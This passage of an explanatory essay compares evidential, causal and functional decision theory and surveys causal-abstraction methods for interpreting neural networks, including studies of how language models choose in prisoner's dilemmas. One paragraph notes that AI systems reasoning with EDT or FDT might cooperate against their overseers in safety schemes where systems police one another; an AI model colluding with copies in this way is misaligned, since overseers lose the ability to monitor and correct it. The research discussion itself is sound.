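|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 495 | $1,000,000 | 5 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty | 5 | $0 | 495 | $1,000 |

On average, players who took one box won $979,000 more than players who took both. But among players whose opaque boxes had the same contents, those who took both won $1,000 more. The hospital's records showed the same kind of reversal, and comparing patients of equal severity gave the right answer there. In his reply, Lewis similarly compares players whose opaque boxes had the same contents, which blocks the back-door path from action to winnings through policy and prediction.

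A supporter of FDT can answer that the player is choosing a policy, and that her policy affects the contents of the box. Adjusting for the contents would then remove most of the effect she wants to measure. A hospital would make the same error if it recorded severity a week after treatment began and then adjusted for it. The players' winnings are therefore compatible with either recommendation. To choose between the recommendations, we have to decide which variable the player controls.

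### Bananas and migraines

EDT looks less attractive when a common cause replaces the predictor. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine, but bananas do not cause migraines.

She has the deficiency with probability 0.2. When she has it, she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. When she doesn't, both probabilities are 0.1. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine −20.

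The deficiency is present on 69% of the days when Cheryl eats a banana and on only 3% of the others. The probability of a migraine is therefore 0.65 if she eats one and 0.12 if she doesn't. Under EDT, the expected utilities are

- banana: 1 − 20 × 0.65 = −12
- no banana: −20 × 0.12 = −2.4.

Under CDT, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way:

- banana: 1 − 20 × 0.26 = −4.2
- no banana: −20 × 0.26 = −5.2.

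The simplest form of EDT recommends that Cheryl give up the harmless pleasure of eating a banana because eating it would be a bad sign. FDT agrees with CDT that she should eat it, since a different policy about bananas would not change her potassium level. FDT therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and eating the banana in this one, which many people find the most intuitive combination.

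Hitchcock observes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation* that probabilistic theories of causation and of rational choice remove spurious correlations in the same way, by comparing cases within carefully chosen groups. In Cheryl's case, the groups are days with the deficiency and days without it, and a banana adds 1 to her utility in both. The name "causal decision theory" suggests that we first need an account of causation to tell us which groups to use. Menzies and Price reversed this order by defining a cause as an effective means for a free agent. Anyone who follows them has to explain how an agent can recognise an effective means without already knowing what causes what.

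### Does a deliberating agent intervene?

Price's 1986 defence of EDT may provide such an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it as follows. If Cheryl knows that she is intervening, she should not believe that her potassium level influences her choice. The causal graph of her situation then has no arrow from deficiency to banana. In that graph, P(migraine | banana) and P(migraine | do(banana)) are both 0.26, so EDT and CDT both recommend the banana.

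A related argument, the tickle defence, relies on self-knowledge. Suppose that the deficiency influences what Cheryl eats only by giving her a craving, and that she can feel whether she has it. Eating a banana then gives her no further evidence about her potassium level, so EDT recommends eating it. The original example rules this out by stipulating that she notices no craving.

Price's argument does not work for Newcomb's problem because the predictor's record covers players who deliberated. If a player believes that her choice is independent of its earlier causes, she must also believe that the predictor cannot foresee it, which contradicts its 99% accuracy. Her choice is also not an intervention under Woodward's definition, because it results from a policy that also affects her winnings through the prediction.

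In CDT, the do-operator is a way to calculate what an action would change, whatever caused the action. A defender of CDT therefore need not claim that the choice is an intervention. A doctor's decision to treat, for example, has causes too, but P(R=1 | do(T=1)) still describes what treatment does.

Agents using the two theories also need different evidence. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an agent using EDT could get its probabilities by watching similar agents face the same problem. An agent using CDT would need results from an experiment that randomly assigned actions to such agents. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must also be unable to foresee these assignments, or the experiment would not measure the actions' causal effects.

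Self-knowledge does not always keep EDT from giving bad advice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI system that trades shares and faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. She asks for $100 million if either there is a scandal or the system would pay if asked, but not both, and her message explains this rule.

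When the message arrives, EDT recommends paying. If the system pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. CDT recommends refusing, because paying cannot prevent a scandal that has or hasn't already happened. Their expected losses before any message arrives are

- a system that would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
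- a system that would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

So the argument that good reasoning should make an agent rich can count against EDT as well as against CDT.

### Transparent boxes

In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the player would take only that box if she saw it full. Suppose she sees the million.

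CDT recommends taking both boxes, which gives the player an extra $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues mistakenly write the opposite in one sentence of their paper, but their table lists the correct recommendation. EDT agrees with CDT because the player can already see what the box contains, so her action provides no further evidence about it.

FDT does not condition on what she sees. It compares policies for the whole problem, assuming that she takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty:

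- leave the $1,000 if the box is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- take both boxes if it is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000, even though the agent can see it and would lose nothing by taking it. A follower of EDT or CDT who could make a binding promise before the prediction would promise to do the same. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it evaluates whole policies without conditioning on the agent's observations. An updateless agent acts as it would have promised to act, even if it never had the chance to promise.

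This version makes sense only if the prediction is about the player's policy. If the predictor tried to forecast her actual choice, she could falsify every prediction by taking one box if and only if the second box was empty. The predictor avoids this contradiction by forecasting what she would do if she saw a full box, because that does not depend on what it puts in the box.

The same reasoning applies to threats. In a second example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the trading system at least $150 million unless it pays her $100 million. She releases it only if she is confident that the system will pay. Once she has released it, CDT recommends paying because that is cheaper. She can predict this, so she releases the virus. A system that reliably refused to pay would not have received the threat.

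### Playing against a copy

A prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program shows that FDT differs from CDT in more than its treatment of observations. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself that cooperates with probability p. Under causal decision theory (CDT), cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so CDT recommends defecting. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent's choice is evidence about what the copy will do. If their choices are certain to match, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so EDT recommends cooperating.

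EDT can recommend cooperating even when the other player is not an exact copy. If the two players make the same choice with probability q, then under EDT cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when q is above 0.75. At q = 0.9, the values are 1.8 and 1.2.

Choosing a policy instead of an action does not by itself lead to cooperation. The copies' shared source code is a common cause of both policies. Physically altering one copy's policy would leave the other's unchanged, so an updateless version of CDT still recommends defecting. FDT recommends cooperating because it intervenes on what the program computes, wherever the program runs. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical notion of causality. Their table compares the three theories with and without updatelessness.

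| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT without updatelessness | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

These differences could affect the safety of AI systems, which developers can copy exactly. MacDermott and colleagues note that some safety proposals have several systems police one another and rely on each one finding it best to act against the others. Systems that used EDT or FDT might instead cooperate against their overseers.

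### A program that reasons about its own output

To apply functional decision theory, an agent must work out what would happen if its program gave a different output. When the program is deterministic, its output for a given input is a mathematical fact. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if such a fact were different.

The standard accounts of counterfactuals have trouble with claims about what would happen if a mathematical fact were different. In Lewis's semantics, no possible world contains a different mathematical fact, so all such claims are trivially true. Conditional probability also fails. If a program is certain to defect, the event that it cooperates has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on that event are undefined.

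Adding a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but can distort the answer. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system that will almost certainly choose an inferior action and would choose the best one only if cosmic rays disrupted its hardware. If it does choose the best action, its hardware has probably been damaged and needs an expensive reset. EDT may therefore rank the best action below the inferior one, even though choosing the best action would not cause the damage.

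The five-and-ten problem shows that a program can even make a bad choice by reasoning correctly from true statements. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10, and consider the sentence S: "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." The program searches for a proof of S. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Someone who can read its code can argue as follows:

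1. If S has a proof, the program will find it and take the $5.
2. The program will then get $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the program does not take the $10.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.

Löb's theorem states that if a suitable formal system can prove "if S has a proof, S is true", it can also prove S. A program that uses such a system and searches for long enough will therefore find a proof of S and take the $5. The program wrongly treats "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10, when the sentence is true only because the program doesn't take the $10.

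A structural causal model would avoid this mistake by replacing the equation for the program's action and leaving the payoffs unchanged. With copies and predictors, we would also need to know which other computations change when the program's output does. Suppose one program cooperates if a large number n is even, and another cooperates if n + 2 is even, so they always do the same thing. If n is even, both cooperate. Whether the second would still have cooperated if the first had defected depends on what we imagine changing. If we imagine that n had been odd, the second would have defected too. If we imagine that only the first program's test had gone differently, the second would still have cooperated. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either interpretation, and no experiment could show what follows from a false mathematical statement.

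Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals existed. In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet explain, even in principle, how an agent using FDT could find out what it needs to know. They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute, because it needs only ordinary probabilities and seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. But updateless EDT still has to condition on impossible events when a program knows which policy it will follow, because the program then assigns probability zero to every other policy.

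### Objections to functional decision theory

Some philosophers reject FDT because of what it recommends. In a case that William MacAskill published in 2019, a player must take either a left box, which is free, or a right box, which costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the player would take the right one. The player can see that the left box contains a bomb, but FDT still recommends taking that box, even though doing so will kill the player.

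A defender of FDT can reply that a player with this policy would almost never face the bomb. The policy saves $100 and carries a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, which most people would accept. MacAskill objects that the player already knows the bomb is there and can live by paying $100, so she is no longer choosing between risks. The disagreement is the same as with the transparent boxes, except that following the policy now means losing her life instead of $1,000.

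Wolfgang Schwarz raised a different kind of case in 2018. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable, but he is very glad to exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT recommends having children because, on its reasoning, a policy of not having them would probably have prevented his birth. CDT recommends against it because nothing he does now can affect whether he was born.

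MacAskill also argued that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. Two calculators could be identical except that the second displays a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the second is used in a country where a minus sign means "positive", both give correct answers. Whether they perform the same computation then seems to depend on how people read the display. If so, what FDT recommends to an agent facing a predictor would depend on a convention for interpreting the predictor's workings.

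The objection is weak for exact copies of a program, because they run the same code however anyone interprets their output. It is more serious for a predictor that uses another method, such as studying a player's past behaviour.

### How language models choose

Researchers have begun to test which of these theories fit language models' choices. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each model made each decision ten times.

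When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a similarity score, the models differed:

- Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.
- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%. Its written reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does.
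- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 70% of trials, but cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

Many models interpreted the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They then had to assume what the other player would do otherwise. With the payoffs used above for the two copies, a player should cooperate at scores above 50% if it assumes that the other would otherwise defect, but only above 75% if it assumes that the other would otherwise make the opposite choice. Most models that reasoned this way assumed defection.

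Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a definition of equilibrium. A player who considers changing strategy assumes that each other player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep their current strategy. The players are in equilibrium if no player would gain from such a change. When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing alone. When b is 1, the players must choose whichever shared strategy is best for all of them. For values of b in between, each player's payoff falls short of that best result by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ times the range of possible payoffs, where n is the number of players. For b = 0.9, the limit is 10% of the range with two players and 34% with five. The models also cooperated less in a game with more than two players.

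Other results suggest that the mention of similarity influenced the models apart from any evidence it provided. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 and other models on questions that distinguish EDT from CDT. Kundu and colleagues report that more capable models tended to have more favourable attitudes to EDT. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on the model, people who helped create the questions point out that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of them, so the trend could equally be towards FDT.

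They also examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. They thought EDT and FDT gave the same answer on 13 of these, so a preference for FDT would not explain the disagreement on those questions. They had set aside another 16 questions that also measured something besides a preference between decision theories. One asked whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her code will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counted as favouring CDT, but someone who prefers EDT might also see no duty to warn her.

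Epoch AI describes DTBench, a benchmark from Redwood Research that separately measures whether a model knows what a decision theory recommends and whether it follows that theory. The benchmark has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

Informal tests have produced more uniform results. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) reports that leading models from early 2026 take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the Smoking Lesion, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. This combination fits FDT, but it also fits EDT with the tickle defence.

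In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025), jacktlab also found that models favoured one box, but warned that their stated reasons might not be their real ones. In a few pilot trials, models seemed less likely to cooperate with a copy of themselves than to take one box, although the two problems have a similar structure. This difference could arise if models had learned the usual answer to a famous puzzle without learning a general way to reason about predictors. However, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models better at reasoning about decision theory in general were more likely to take one box, which counts against that explanation.

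## Causal abstraction and interventions inside neural networks

The reasons a language model gives for a choice may not have produced that choice. Studying its behaviour leaves a similar doubt, because observers can sometimes reconstruct a world model from an agent's decisions without learning whether the agent uses one. To find out, researchers can intervene on the network itself.

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes a new list from earlier ones. This calculation is a structural causal model in which each activation is a variable and the weights learned in training determine its equation. Researchers can read every variable and set any of them to any value, so they don't have to worry about hidden confounders like unrecorded severity in the hospital example. They can also run the same input with and without an intervention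 and observe both outcomes, which is impossible with a patient.

A neural network's billions of activations and their equations form a correct causal model of the network, but nobody could understand it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the hard part is finding high-level causal regularities among these details. A useful explanation has only a few variables, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and researchers have to work out which activations, if any, correspond to them.

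Many researchers start with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents it. Showing that a network uses information requires changing the activations, as researchers did with the board representation in the Othello network.

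### Three ways to add three numbers

Geiger and colleagues explain their method with a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, then adds z to the result. This is a small causal model with one intermediate variable, S = x + y. The location of S in the network is also part of the hypothesis.

An interchange intervention tests this hypothesis. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the source, and copies the activations at the chosen location. She then runs it on another input, called the base, but replaces the activations at that location with the copied ones and lets the later layers run with the copied activations in place.

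Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The network normally outputs 6 for the base. In the small model, the intervention changes S from 3 to 9, so the predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12.

Suppose three simple networks each have a last layer that adds the contents of two internal locations. All three give the correct total for every input, so we cannot tell them apart by their ordinary behaviour. The table shows what happens when a researcher replaces the contents of the first location.

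| Network | First location | Second location | Predicted output | Observed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | z | 12 | 12 |
| B | x | y + z | 12 | 9 |
| C | x + y + z | 0 | 12 | 15 |

Only network A behaves as the hypothesis predicts, but a single match would be weak evidence. With (4, 2, 6) as the source, the prediction is 9, and network B also outputs 9 because y happens to be 2 in both inputs.

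Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network gives the same output as the high-level model. Over all pairs of inputs, it is 100% for network A and 10% for networks B and C. Network B matches the model's output only when both inputs have the same y, and network C does so only when they have the same z.

Even a location with no influence on the output would score 6.7%, because two inputs sometimes have the same x + y. This baseline can be much higher in tasks with only two or three possible answers. Geiger and colleagues therefore focus especially on pairs of inputs where the hypothesis predicts that the answer will change.

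### When one model abstracts another

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition. An alignment assigns a separate group of the network's variables to each variable in the high-level model, with a rule for translating the group's activations into a high-level value. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result:

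- Intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting activations.
- Translate the intervention, perform it on the high-level model, and let that model run.

Any alignment simplifies through some combination of ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. In network A, for example, the inputs (1, 5) and (2, 4) for x and y give the same value of S.

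The definition covers only interventions on the network that have a counterpart in the high-level model. In practice, these are usually interchange interventions, because an arbitrary activation may have no high-level meaning. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) similarly suggests that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to consider only values that arise in the model.

Exact abstraction is rare in trained networks, so researchers measure how close a network comes with interchange intervention accuracy. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) introduced interchange interventions and tested whether BERT, an early language model, stored and used relations between words, such as that all pugs are dogs.

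The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a harder task. Given two sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", a network had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A network based on BERT answered 88.5% of the test questions correctly, while an LSTM, an older type of network, answered 46.3%. The researchers tested the hypotheses that a network computes how matching phrases in the two sentences are related and then uses these relations to reach its answer.

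Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that each network had answered correctly and tested all one million ordered pairs. They looked for the largest set of examples within which every exchange had the predicted result. For almost every type of phrase, this set was substantial for BERT and much smaller for the LSTM. Probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly all the locations examined in BERT, but interventions showed that BERT used it at only a few of them.

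These results support the explanation only within the sets where the exchanges worked. Since Geiger and colleagues selected the sets after seeing the results, it might fit new examples less well.

### Variables spread over many neurons

Each activation belongs to a unit called a neuron, but a network need not store each variable in its own neuron. In an example from the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues, a network outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Its two internal neurons store the inputs on axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs.

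Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0). The neurons hold (0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.94, −0.34) for the source. Replacing only the first input with its source value should give (1, 1) and an output of 1. But replacing the first neuron's value gives (0.94, 0.94), which corresponds to inputs of about (0.56, 1.20), and the output is still 0. Replacing the value along the tilted axis instead changes only the first input and gives the correct output of 1.

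Distributed alignment search looks for such axes automatically. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes it, the method leaves the network unchanged and learns a small set of perpendicular directions. It adjusts these directions until interchange interventions along them produce the outputs the high-level model predicts. Because the training optimises for the same behaviour that researchers use as evidence, they have to check the result on input pairs left out of training.

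### Tracing effects through language models

Another line of work began with the question of which parts of a network carry the effect of a word. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. After the words "The nurse said that", the model may consider "she" more likely than "he". The researchers compared three changes:

- **Total effect:** replace "nurse" with "man" and let the whole network respond.
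- **Indirect effect:** keep "nurse", but give one component the activation it would have had with "man".
- **Direct effect:** replace "nurse" with "man", but keep the component's activation from "nurse".

As an invented example, suppose the odds of "he" against "she" are 0.2 after "nurse" and 10 after "man". The total effect is a fiftyfold increase. If changing only the component raises the odds from 0.2 to 2, its indirect effect is a tenfold increase.

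Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. In one test on the smallest version of GPT-2, changing about 10 of its 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words, had as much effect as changing all of them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) places later methods in the same tradition, including activation patching, the general name for copying activations from one run into another.

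In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They asked it whether an amount of money lay between two prices, and tested four hypotheses about how it decided. Hypotheses in which the model checked the amount against the price limits fitted well. The best complete explanation had two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. A hypothesis in which the model measured the distance from the midpoint fitted much worse, although it would give the same answers. The alignment also held when the researchers changed the instructions, which suggests that it did not depend on one prompt.

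### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a language model stores a fact. For example, a researcher adds random noise to the activations for "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer outputs "Paris" as the tower's location. She then restores the original activations one place at a time. If restoring one place brings back "Paris", that place appears to carry the fact. Meng and colleagues used such results to choose which layers to edit to change a fact.

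Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in 2023, mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They edited facts at different layers and found that the success of each edit was almost unrelated to the tracing result for that fact and layer. The choice of layer explained most of the variation in success, and the tracing results explained at most about three percentage points more. Edits often worked at layers where tracing had shown little sign of the fact.

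This finding undermines the inference that a place where one kind of intervention succeeds is also the best place for another kind. It does not show that causal tracing gives false results, because tracing identifies activations that can restore an answer, while editing changes weights so that the model gives a new one.

### Backup components

Disabling a component is a but-for test, and it can miss a cause that has a backup, as in preemption. Kevin Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 in 2022. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a few attention heads copy "Mary" into the answer. When the researchers disabled these heads, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

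Aaron Mueller argued in 2024 that interpretability methods based on simple counterfactual comparisons have a general weakness. If several components are each sufficient for an outcome, removing any one of them changes little, so these methods may miss them all.

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition suggests a remedy for preemption. Suppose a main component contributes 10 to the right answer, and a backup contributes 0 while the main component works and 9 when it doesn't. Disabling the main component lowers the total only from 10 to 9. If the researcher also holds the backup at its actual value of 0, the total falls to 0, which shows the main component's full contribution.

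To do this, the researcher has to know which components to hold fixed. When two components are both active and either alone is enough to produce the behavior, she has to disable them together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or four. Backups therefore make a negative result hard to interpret, but a well-chosen combination of interventions can still show that a component matters.

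Mueller's second objection is that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. Suppose component B copies the value of A, and C is on only when B is above zero. Changing A from 1 to 2 changes B to 2, and changing B from 1 to 0 switches C off, but changing A from 1 to 2 leaves C on. A researcher who tests each link separately and joins them into a chain could therefore claim an effect that did not occur. She can avoid this by also testing whether the change she is studying at the start of the chain affects the end.

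### Directions that are normally dormant

Searching for directions can also produce false positives. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that can be illustrated with a network that has three internal numbers and takes an input of either −1 or 1.

- The first number copies the input, but nothing reads it.
- The second number is always 0.
- The third number copies the input.

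The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it always equals the input. Only the third number carries the information that the network uses.

With −1 as the base and 1 as the source, the internal states are (−1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 1). Exchanging the first number has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and exchanging the second has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. But exchanging the component along the diagonal between the first and second numbers gives (0, 1, −1). The output is then 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, as if the researcher had found the direction that stores the input. The intervention uses the first number, which doesn't normally affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

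Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction is not necessarily misleading just because part of it has no effect on later layers. Suppose a network stores its input in two numbers, but its output depends only on the first. The diagonal between them is still a reasonable description of where the network stores the input, although the network uses only half of it.

In these small cases, a researcher can separate the illusion from the genuine representation by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeating the exchange. The effect disappears in the first network, where only the dormant number is left, but remains in the second, where the number left carries the input. Large networks are harder to judge because later layers may use a direction on some inputs and ignore it on others.

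### Several explanations for one network

An explanation may not be unique even when every intervention works as predicted. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively through small networks trained on simple logical functions. They found different sets of components that reproduced the same behaviour, and different algorithms that matched the same network.

The addition task shows how this can happen. Suppose a network stores x, y and z in three separate places and its last layer adds all three at once. One researcher claims that the network first computes x + y, and treats the first two places together as storing that sum. With the same base and source as before, replacing the base values in those two places with the source values gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as she predicts. Another researcher claims that the network first computes y + z. Replacing the values in the last two places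 gives 1 + 5 + 6, which also happens to be 12, as he predicts.

Both hypotheses pass for every possible pair of inputs, so each has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. But neither partial sum appears anywhere in the network. The hypotheses pass because the definition of abstraction lets researchers merge values, and so treat two stored numbers as their sum.

Each hypothesis is still true in a limited sense, because the combined effect of two stored numbers depends only on their sum. A researcher can use either hypothesis to predict the results of these exchanges. Méloux and colleagues considered a similar pragmatic reply, that explanations may not have to be unique if they let people predict and control the network.

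The difference matters for other interventions. If someone changes only the stored value of y and treats this as a change to the sum, the explanation based on x + y still gives the right answer, but it leaves out the fact that x and y can be changed separately. Requiring each high-level variable to occupy a single number would exclude both hypotheses here, as well as genuine variables that networks spread over several numbers.

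### When the translation does the computing

The problem becomes much worse if researchers can use any translation between activations and high-level variables. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can align any network with any algorithm. They also achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on completing sentences about people such as Mary and John, using language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

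This is possible because different inputs usually produce different activations. A flexible translation can use the activations to identify the input, calculate what the algorithm would do, and select activations that produce the required output. The translation then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

Allowing only simple translations, such as rotations, reduces the risk of finding variables that do not exist, but it can miss real ones. It assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and there is growing evidence that they store some in more complicated ways.

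Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even simple translations can be misleading. One direction may separate inputs by some property while another controls the output. A translation can connect the two, so that exchanging the first changes the second, even though the network does not normally connect them. They call the result a parasite feature.

For example, suppose one number inside a model is −1 for sentences about a man and 1 for sentences about a woman, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. A second number determines the form of the next verb, which is singular if the number is negative and plural if it is positive. All the sentences have singular subjects, so the second number is always −1. The base sentence is about a man and has the state (−1, −1), and the source sentence is about a woman and has the state (1, −1).

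Swapping the component along the diagonal moves the base to (0, 0), which is on the boundary between singular and plural. A linear translation can move it further by adding the difference in the first coordinate, which is 2, to both coordinates. The new state is then (1, 1), and the model produces a plural verb. The test would then support the absurd hypothesis that the model makes verbs plural when the subject is a woman.

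Sutter and colleagues found such a translation in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They also proved that one exists whenever the two directions are clear enough and the inputs in each group are close enough together. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

### Benchmarks and the missing carry

Nobody would propose the hypothesis about women and plural verbs, so that false positive is harmless. A more plausible case comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025 to compare methods on a shared set of four tasks and five models. One part measures how well methods find the components responsible for a behaviour, and the other measures how well they locate a particular variable from a hypothesised algorithm.

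Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables on the benchmark. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many rarely active features, did no better than individual neurons. A high score can support a claim about the network only if the benchmark's tests exclude false positives.

One task in MIB is adding two-digit numbers. The hypothesis is that a model uses a variable for whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the hypothesis is right and a researcher replaces the carry variable in the first sum with the one from the second, the model should answer 81. The language model Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of these sums, but researchers could not find a carry variable in it when they limited their search to rotations.

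Sutter and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible translation, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear change to just two of the resulting dimensions. This translation controlled the tens digit with high accuracy. They moved the model's internal state to many points in this two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answers changed. One direction separated the sums with a carry from those without, while a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. In a comparison task where the model does match verbs to singular or plural subjects, the same direction separated the inputs and changed the outputs.

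The model's accuracy also hardly depended on the two dimensions. Removing them reduced it from 99.1% to 98.8%, a larger drop than removing two random dimensions typically caused, which left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components might have compensated for the loss, so this test alone cannot prove that the dimensions are unused.

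The same carry signal could also be made to raise or lower answers by amounts other than 10. If a method can make a supposed carry variable add the wrong amount, its success with the right amount is weak evidence that the model uses that variable to carry. Testing absurd hypotheses alongside plausible ones would therefore be a useful control.

The distinction between parasite features and genuine ones is not yet precise, because it depends on whether two directions operate independently in the network, which Sutter and colleagues define only informally. This matters for attempts to get around the impossibility theorem on honest reporting by inspecting a system's internal state, because a direction that separates true statements from false ones may not affect the system's answers.

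### Choosing the variables later

All these tests begin with a proposed algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that researchers typically have to specify the full high-level model before they can investigate it causally. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that does not require a fixed list of variables.

Garrabrant and colleagues start from the claim that causal graphs cannot properly represent a variable together with its parts. Suppose a network's output depends on the average of many activations, plus random noise. A graph might have arrows from the activations to the average and from the average to the output. Someone who knows all the activations can calculate the average, so she learns nothing more about the output by being told the average. But the arrow from the average to the output implies that the two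 could be dependent even given the activations. They prove that no graph represents exactly the right independences in this case.

Causal abstraction avoids the problem by using separate models for the detailed and the simplified descriptions, with a translation between them. A factored space model puts both in one model. It starts from independent sources of randomness, called factors, and treats anything that can be calculated from them as a variable. It then uses three definitions:

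- The **history** of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it.
- Two variables are **structurally independent** if their histories have no factor in common.
- One variable is **before** another if its history is contained in the other's.

Suppose the factors are two coin tosses. The history of the first toss contains one factor, while the history of whether the coins match contains both, so the first toss is before the match. If both coins are fair, knowing the first toss does not help predict a match. This is a numerical coincidence, because if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, a match becomes slightly more likely when the first coin lands heads. The two tosses themselves remain independent however biased the coins are.

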